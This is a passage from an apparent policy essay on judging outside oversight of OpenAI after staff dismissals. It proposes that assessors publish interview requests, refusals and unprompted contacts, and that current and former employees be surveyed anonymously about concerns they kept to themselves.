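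The number of conversations with evaluators is harder to interpret, because the new assessors arrived after the dismissals and gave employees more people to talk to, so the total could rise even if each employee had become less willing to talk. Assessors could instead publish how many employees they asked to interview, how many declined, how many approached them unprompted, and how often OpenAI refused to confirm what an employee had said. An outside body could also survey staff anonymously about whether they had kept a concern to themselves since October, and why. The survey would need to include former employees, since those most affected may have left.
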